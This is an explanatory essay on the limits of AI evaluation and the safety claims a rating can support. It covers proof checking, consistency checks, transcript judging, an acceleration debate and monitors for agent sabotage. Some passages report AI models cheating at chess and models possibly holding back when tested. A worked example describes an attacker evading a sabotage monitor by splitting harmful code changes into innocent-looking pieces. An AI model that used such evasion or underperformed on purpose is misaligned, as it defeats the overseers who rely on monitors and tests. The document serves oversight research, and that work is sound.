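The evaluator learns only how strong the engines are relative to their pool, and separating two closely matched engines can take many games. An engine with a true expected score of 51% against another is 7 Elo points ahead. Without draws, that lead reaches two standard errors after about 10,000 games. Luck, as in Game Arena's poker matches, raises the number further.

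### A proof that nobody has to follow

People can also check a mathematical proof without understanding how someone found it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it all, while one of the checking programs took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

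A day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. This depended on answering a few questions that are much easier than following the proof.

The most important question is whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

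A proof can also assume something it shouldn't. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis from someone who had added the hypothesis as an axiom. Sutherland found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and Sutherland's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

The checking programs could have faults, so the community used several, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them have a mathematical guarantee, which rests on set theory, that they will reject any invalid proof. The community also ran the checks on an exported file that contained only the raw proof, so malicious code in the original could not affect them. Sutherland ran his checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This doesn't make them circular, because dozens of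 people compiled the proof and got the same exported file, and the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on who starts them.

This certainty is stronger than our confidence that Deep Blue will win, which depends on knowing that it searches for winning moves. The proof would be just as valid if a random process had produced it, so we don't need to know anything about its author, but we can't be certain of anything until the proof exists. A valid proof shows that Alpöge and Claude could solve this problem, but not how many others they tried or how likely they are to solve the next one.

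### Where the checks run out

Tasks that can be checked automatically may not represent the rest of a model's work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, where they can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where correctness is harder to verify.

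METR's latest tests support that warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A rating based on games, proofs and programs could therefore be accurate for that kind of work but much too high for research planning. Both judgement tasks also depend on people whose judgement METR trusts, so they will be hard to use once models have better judgement than METR's staff.

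### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart is not the problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge. Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each of which belongs to one specialist's field:

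1. For each question, pick one of the K answers at random.
2. Ask the specialist in that field whether it is the correct answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, record it as an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, record it as a complementary label, which means an answer known to be wrong.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is A, and look only at the questions with a complementary label. When the model is right, it never chooses the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the random pick makes each of them equally likely to be the one ruled out. It therefore avoids the ruled-out answer with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). The overall share of questions on which it does so is

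q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The evaluator does not need to know the correct answers.

Because each complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options per question and A is the model's accuracy. This is about 4 times as many for a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, and 71 times for a model with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions.

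In experiments by Yin and colleagues, complementary labels gave a more precise estimate of accuracy with four options than with 16. On 300 four-option medical exam questions, gpt-5-nano's estimated accuracy from complementary labels was 92.7%, the same as its accuracy on the full set, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Yin and colleagues also asked a model to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Its estimated accuracy was 19% from ordinary labels and 11% from complementary labels, the latter with a standard error of 16 points. Combining the two kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, usually gave a smaller error than either alone.

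The researchers generated the complementary labels in these experiments from known answers, without specialists, so every label was correct. Real experts make mistakes, and the formula multiplies the resulting error by K − 1. Suppose a model is always right, but 1% of the labels rule out the correct answer. The model then avoids the ruled-out answer 99% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 97% with four options and only 85% with 16.

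The method also needs a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a large software system fails, for instance, the engineers for each part may be able to rule out their own, even if nobody knows where the bug is.

### Consistency checks

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still spot some errors. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of the forecasts is too high by 10 points or more.

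Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this kind of test for superhuman systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that a chess engine gave different evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, which a record can't do. A model acting as a judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. In each case, the researchers knew something was wrong without knowing the right evaluation, forecast or decision.

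Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is consistent about any event and its opposite. Asking whether each of three candidates will win, when exactly one must, exposes this forecaster because the probabilities add up to 150%. But a forecaster who gave each candidate a one-third chance would pass this check too, without knowing anything about them.

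Paleka and colleagues later found, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy on questions that will take years to settle, as long as nobody trains models to be consistent for its own sake. Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem by requiring answers to be both consistent and correct, so it can only use questions that people can answer.

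Agreement among several answers from the same model is also weak evidence, because they can all contain the same mistake. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. They count program execution results, formal proof checks and game outcomes as feedback grounded in something outside the model.

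### Comparing how models solve easy problems

Once all the leading models solve every problem in a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. Their transcripts, the full records of how they solved the problems, still might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether a judge could use transcripts of easy problems to predict how well models would do on harder ones.

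The researchers recreated the situation with past models. For each half-year, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. Any problem that the three best reference models all solved counted as easy. They used the remaining problems to estimate every model's true ability with IRT. The language-model judges saw only easy problems that the models had solved correctly, so they couldn't use wrong answers as a clue.

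In the most successful method, a judge compared two transcripts at a time. Comparisons with the reference models, whose abilities were known, then placed a new model on the ability scale, much as games against rated opponents give a new chess player a rating. The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models, the only estimate that equal scores on the easy problems would justify.

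Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 1.37 with the baseline and 0.26 with paired comparisons. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 1.2 and 0.5 units of ability. On the Rasch scale, overestimating ability by 0.5 would turn a true 50% chance of solving a problem into a forecast of about 62%.

| Field | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, paired comparisons |
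|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The baseline was easy to beat. New models are usually better than those of the previous half-year, so the older models' average is usually too low a forecast. A forecaster who added the usual half-yearly gain to that average would probably have done better than 1.37 without reading any transcripts. In individual fields, the improvements were statistically significant only for coding and cybersecurity.

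Other ways of using the same transcripts did much worse, though. Scoring each transcript on its own gave an error of 1.01, and a method based on features such as length and writing style gave 0.86. Neither was significantly better than the baseline across all fields. The judges therefore seem to have picked up on more than the style effects that can mislead judges elsewhere.

The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to find out which ones the judges relied on. Removing the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the records of tool use raised it to 0.79 in cybersecurity but didn't change it in coding. Removing the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference in any of the three fields. Useful information was spread throughout the transcripts, so a judge that can read only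 part of a long one may still do well.

The most encouraging result for measuring superhuman ability is that the comparisons' error didn't grow as new models moved further above the best reference model, whereas every other method's error did. The comparisons also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judges couldn't see those models' reasoning.

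The method failed badly in early 2025, when companies introduced the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With models from late 2024 as references, the squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges put the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On the Rasch scale, this would mean that the models would solve 89% to 95% of the problems on which they were forecast to have an even chance. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37.

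That was the worst failure, but in mathematics and science paired comparisons also did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested, including early 2026 for mathematics. The judges can extrapolate to stronger models as long as those models work in much the same way as the references. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether the next model will, and for anyone worried about what a model might do, underestimating its ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

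### Why a pass gives a floor but no ceiling

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that what any test can show is limited by what the evaluator can tell apart. Hidden ability is more often explained by evaluators not trying hard enough to bring it out, for instance with better prompts.

Suppose an evaluator can tell blue from green but not light from dark. This evaluator would sort four paint chips into two groups, {light blue, dark blue} and {light green, dark green}. Mahran calls such a grouping a partition.

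The evaluator shows an examinee each chip in turn and asks for a matching one. Any reply that looks the same to the evaluator counts as correct. Mahran calls this the echo test.

An examinee who sees only light and dark must fail. Light blue and light green look identical to them, so they give the same reply to both. That reply can't look both blue and green to the evaluator, so it is wrong at least once.

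An examinee who sees only blue and green passes, and so does one who can tell all four chips apart and hands back the exact match every time. The evaluator sees no difference between their replies. A pass therefore shows that the examinee can at least tell blue from green, but not whether the examinee can see anything more.

| What the examinee can tell apart | Evaluator who sees blue and green | Evaluator who sees light and dark |
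|---|---|---|
| Blue from green only | Pass | Fail |
| Light from dark only | Fail | Pass |
| All four chips | Pass | Pass |

Mahran proves that this holds in general. If the examinee can make every distinction the evaluator can, it can pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. No such test reveals more about what the examinee can tell apart than the echo test does. Harder questions don't help if the evaluator can't tell which answers are better.

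Asking the examinee doesn't help either. Someone who looks at two chips separately and sees them as identical can't report that they differ. Likewise, the evaluator can't find its own limits without a sharper evaluator.

### What the proof assumes

In this argument, an examinee is a fixed rule that turns what it perceives into a reply, with no memory of earlier questions. Any random numbers it uses to make choices count as part of the question. Two inputs are either fully distinguishable or not at all, and the reply reaches the evaluator unchanged.

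A real language model often gives different answers to the same question, so evaluators have to repeat their tests. Repetition also makes success by luck unlikely, since an examinee who guessed between blue and green at random would get 20 chips in a row right about once in a million attempts. The floor also covers only the cases the evaluator has tried, and an evaluator can try all four chips but not every possible prompt.

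An agent must be able to tell apart situations that call for different actions to do a task well, but this ability doesn't guarantee good performance. A machine that can only copy its input passes the echo test perfectly. A doctor who can't distinguish two scans that call for different treatments will get at least one patient's treatment wrong, but a doctor who can distinguish them may still treat both patients badly.

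An evaluator who concludes from a failure that the examinee can't make a distinction must also assume that the examinee was trying to pass and knew what the evaluator would accept. Behaviour alone therefore can't prove that an ability is missing.

The result limits what tests can prove, not what they can make probable. Transcript judging can estimate a model's ability rather than just a minimum, but only by assuming that new models resemble the reference models. The estimates were fairly good while that assumption held. When it stopped holding in early 2025, they were far too low, and the judges' comparisons showed no sign of the problem.

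### Sharper evaluators and different ones

An evaluator that can make finer distinctions can establish a higher floor on an examinee's ability. If the evaluator learns to tell light blue from dark blue, an examinee who can only tell blue from green will now fail, so a pass shows more. The evaluator can also be a program, such as a Lean checker, which can tell valid proofs from invalid ones even when no mathematician could read them in full. It can therefore establish a floor far above anyone's unaided ability to judge proofs. It still gives no ceiling, since a system that proves one theorem may be able to prove much harder ones.

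Several limited evaluators can also jointly single out an examinee whom none of them could single out alone. In the table, each evaluator passes two of the three examinees, but only the examinee who can tell all four chips apart passes both. The second evaluator helps by seeing different colors from the first, not by being sharper. A second evaluator who also saw only blue and green would add nothing.

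Mahran states this as an exact condition: a new monitor adds to what a group can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of cases that all the existing monitors confuse. A developer can test for this before adding a monitor. Suppose there are 40 pairs of recorded runs, each with one run that contains a staged sabotage attempt and one that is harmless, and each of three monitors gives the same report on both runs in every pair. A fourth monitor that separates 15 of those pairs is worth adding, even if it does worse than the other three on ordinary cases. If it had a higher overall score but separated none of the pairs, the group still couldn't distinguish the runs in any of them.

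## Deciding which safety claims a rating can support

Suppose the developer adds that fourth monitor, and the group now catches more of the staged sabotage. Someone still has to decide what this result shows about safety. Evaluators can use a rating to predict how often a system will succeed at the goal they scored, but not to judge whether that goal is the one we want or to predict what else the system will do while pursuing it.

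### What the score leaves out

When researchers set AI models to play Stockfish, some of the models cheated. If a results table recorded only who won, the cheating would raise the models' ratings. Skill can also serve the wrong goal, so a high rating is reassuring only if the system pursues the right goal when it matters. If Deep Blue's programmers had made it search for the quickest way to lose, the same computing power would have made it very good at losing.

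Side effects need a calculation of their own. The chance of harm on a task is

P(harm) = P(success) × P(harm if it succeeds) + P(failure) × P(harm if it fails),

and a rating supplies only P(success) and P(failure). Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of its tasks and destroys someone's data in 1% of its successes and 5% of its failures. The chance of harm is 1.4% per task. A new version completes 98%, but it takes more shortcuts and destroys data in 2% of its successes. The chance of harm is now about 2.1%. The agent's rating has risen by 294 points, and it does harm almost one and a half times as often.

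Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* argues more generally that if we can't foresee a smarter-than-human system's steps, any of them could be harmful, so nobody can certify the system as safe in advance.

Yampolskiy's argument is right that we can't foresee the agent's steps, but we can still guarantee some limits on outcomes. An agent that can spend only from an account containing £500 can't lose more than £500, whatever it buys. This works as long as the agent can't get around the limit and the limit covers the harm in question. The £500 cap doesn't stop the agent from publishing a customer's address, for example. The guarantee comes from the account, and the agent's rating matters only for judging whether the agent could get around the limit.

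People use ratings to support four common kinds of safety claim, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### "It will succeed at least this often"

This claim is the closest to what a rating measures. Suppose a monitor catches 180 of 200 staged sabotage attempts chosen at random from a large collection. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 86% of attempts in that collection under the same conditions.

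The 86% is an average over the collection. Suppose 20 of the 200 attempts hid harmful code in configuration files, and the monitor caught 5 of those and 175 of the other 180. If an AI always used configuration files, the monitor would catch only 25% of its attempts.

Claims of very high reliability are harder to support. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success and 5.4 hours at 80%. If METR's curve holds at every task length, the model reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes or less. Even that estimate may be too high. If the model fails one task in 50 because it misreads its instructions, however short the task, it can't reach 99% at any length.

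### "It cannot do this"

A rating never implies that a task is impossible. In the Elo model, a system rated 1,000 points below a task still has a 0.3% chance of success. If it can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the cyber ranges run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability. According to *How good is Mythos?*, completing the range meant finishing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. Until then, an evaluator could have said that no model had done this. But a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a 26% chance of success on each one.

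A claim in February 2026 that no model could complete the range would have been out of date by April. A claim that models cannot do something therefore needs a date, a list of the models it covers and a plan for testing the next model.

Passing a test shows a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, so a claim that a model can't do something also has to assume that the model was trying, as Mahran points out.

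When models have passed most of the tests, developers may turn to weaker evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the relevant tests, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence could not support the conclusion. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.

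Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Contacting only those who gave worrying answers could also bias the result, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

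METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It also found that even with a better survey, the argument would overlook that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. An evaluator therefore also has to ask how fast AI is improving.

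### "Progress is not speeding up"

Anthropic looks for acceleration with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared with the public ones. Anthropic plots the scores against time, splits the trend at an earlier model and fits a straight line to each part. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, and a ratio above 1 suggests acceleration.

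The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic described the model's abilities and risks, gave three versions of the calculation.

| Model where the trend splits | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The 4.28 figure is the least reliable of the three, because only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of 3 points in one score changes the slope by 18 points a year. Errors of that size are plausible, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic accepted that the trend had steepened but attributed this to advances by human researchers rather than to help from AI.

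Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card fitted a single line to the scores of eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error range and amounts to about four weeks of progress. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months. Anyone who followed only the Opus models would have seen no acceleration. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't count as an advance and had no direct effect on the slope ratio.

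A jump of that size also makes inability claims outdated sooner. If a dangerous ability was four months away on the old trend, a model five months ahead of that trend may already have it.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation has to be a plausible cause. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In the private version, Anthropic also conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above two.

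No index is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

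The choice of models matters even within one company. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule out that reading. An outsider who has only the public scores can't check it against the internal models.

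Measuring a slope accurately doesn't show what caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI. Each company's best scores began rising about twice as fast just once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025.

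The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method might raise the pace once, whereas better AI researchers could keep raising it. The public data don't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best fitted three measures of progress, but that several accelerating curves did about as well on any one measure. METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

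A modest slope ratio is also compatible with a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra reasons that because growth in computing power accounts for part of the progress, doubling the overall pace without extra computing power would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding those methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the work would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Equal dependence is a simplifying assumption, but the calculation shows why a ratio slightly below two offers little reassurance.

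Crossing this early warning threshold would not by itself mean that the models were dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed it, but agreed with the company that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

Developers have also considered measuring progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the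 later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would have missed that gain, and it would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning.

On the evidence from 2026, a claim that progress at Anthropic was not speeding up would fail. A claim that it had sped up by less than a factor of two would also fail, because METR's range extends well above two. To support a claim of this kind, a developer would need a slope ratio whose whole error range stayed below the threshold for every reasonable choice of starting point and models, including unreleased ones. Even then, the ratio would describe only the work that went into existing models. For earlier warning, METR recommended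 tracking measures such as the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic has since started to publish other figures, including how much of its AI research is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### "A weaker overseer will catch a stronger system"

Engels and colleagues predicted that oversight would succeed less often as the rating gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grew. At a gap of 400 points, their predicted success rates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% depending on the task. So a gap in general ratings can't support a claim about how often oversight will succeed at a particular task. Supporting that claim requires testing the overseer and the system it will oversee on that task.

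The catch rate also needs to be reported with a false alarm rate, because an overseer can catch all sabotage by flagging every action. Suppose one action in 10,000 is sabotage, and an overseer flags 90% of sabotage and 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Reviewers would have to check about 112 alarms to find each real case, and they might soon stop looking carefully.

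How much safety a catch rate provides depends on how many missed attempts it takes to cause serious harm. If a monitor catches ten out of eleven attempts and a single miss does irreversible damage, each attempt has a one in eleven chance of causing that damage. If serious damage instead takes five undetected attempts in a row, and the operators shut the system down after any catch, the chance that all five go undetected is about one in 161,000, assuming the attempts are independent. But if a method that evades the monitor once will evade it every time, the system can repeat that method, and the chance is again one in eleven.

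### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some harms are so serious that even one failure in 1,000 is too many. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly

p = 3 / n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
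|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Running 300,000 trials takes about seven months at one trial a minute, day and night. A single failure raises the required number to about 474,000.

The test is also hard to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about one in six million.

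A developer can't reliably infer a very low failure rate from a large rating lead, because most of the results behind ratings come from much closer contests, and different curves can fit those results equally well. In the Elo formula, a lead of 2,000 points, which a developer could reach by adding up smaller leads, means a failure rate of one in 100,000. A curve based on the normal distribution can be scaled to match Elo's 91% success rate for a 400-point lead. At 200 points, Elo's curve gives 76% and the normal curve gives 75%, and it would take thousands of games to tell them apart. At 2,000 points, the normal curve gives one failure in 80 billion, compared with one in 100,000 for Elo's.

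Both could be far too optimistic, because rare failures often have causes unrelated to skill. If the monitor's server crashes once in 1,000 runs, the monitor fails at least that often, whatever its rating. Only trials of the whole system, server included, would reveal this.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the monitor always does the same thing in the same scenario. Those 1,000 runs contain only 50 independent trials, so the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

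Trials are even less independent when an opponent adapts. Suppose one in every 100,000 possible inputs fools a monitor. Random trials would measure that failure rate. But an attacker who can try 1,000 inputs a day on a copy of the monitor will find a bad one after about 100 days on average, and can then use it every time. KataGo had a long record of wins, but it still lost once an adversary had found the ring attack. A failure rate from random trials doesn't apply against such an opponent, so the developer has to estimate how much effort an attack takes.

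### From a results table to a verdict

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software. The developer claims that its new monitor will catch at least 90% of any attempts by the agent to slip in harmful changes. As evidence, the developer presents results from tests in which an older model and the agent were instructed to attempt sabotage.

| Monitor | Attacker | Attempts | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
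| Old | Older model | 200 | 150 |
| Old | Agent | 200 | 100 |
| New | Older model | 200 | 195 |

The new monitor has never faced the agent, so the claim of a 90% catch rate relies on a fitted rating. Against the older model, the old monitor's odds of a catch are 3 to 1 and the new monitor's are 39 to 1, or 13 times as high. The old monitor's odds against the agent are even, so the forecast for the new monitor is 13 to 1, or a 93% chance of a catch. Because there are so few misses in the data, the 95% range runs from 83% to 97%, which already puts the 90% claim in doubt.

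An evaluator then runs the missing pairing. The new monitor catches 170 of the agent's 200 attempts, or 85%. This is inside the forecast's range, so it doesn't clearly show that one rating per player is too few. But the direct result has a narrower range, 80% to 90%, so the evaluator uses it instead of the forecast.

The developer's records show that the new monitor was the best of ten versions tested against the older model. Luck probably inflated its count of 195 catches, which may be why the forecast was too high. The developer had already chosen this version before it made the 170 catches, so the selection didn't inflate that count.

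Next, the evaluator trains an attacker against a copy of the monitor. Within a week, the attacker gets 120 of 200 harmful changes past the monitor by splitting each one into several innocent-looking pieces. The claim can now cover only an agent that has had no chance to practise against the monitor.

The staged changes were also short, while the agent's real ones often run to thousands of lines. In 200 new attempts of realistic length, the monitor raises the alarm 156 times. A language model had judged whether each alarm was good enough to act on, so the evaluator checks the alarms against the record of where the sabotage was. Twelve are well written but point to the wrong part of the code, which leaves 144 real catches, or 72%, with a lower limit of about two-thirds.

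This result covers only sabotage that the evaluator could recognise. The agent may know subtler methods, and it may not have done its best when told to attack. The result therefore applies to attempts like the staged ones and does not set an upper limit on what the agent could do.

The company also wants to know how often harm will occur. The evaluator inspects 1,000 independent routine tasks and finds no sabotage, so the agent probably attempts it in fewer than 0.3% of tasks, assuming it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If the monitor misses at most a third of attempts, harmful changes get through in at most 0.1% of tasks. The company plans to give the agent 2,000 tasks a day, so the evidence is compatible with two harmful changes a day.

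The evaluator rejects the 90% claim, but the results support a narrower one. If the current version of the agent hasn't practised against the monitor, the monitor catches at least two-thirds of its sabotage on changes of realistic length, provided the sabotage resembles the staged attempts. This claim expires when the developer updates the agent or gives it new tools. If the company can undo any change within the hour, the monitor may be worth having as one protection among several. For changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting customers' records, the company should require a person's approval or remove the agent's permission to make them.
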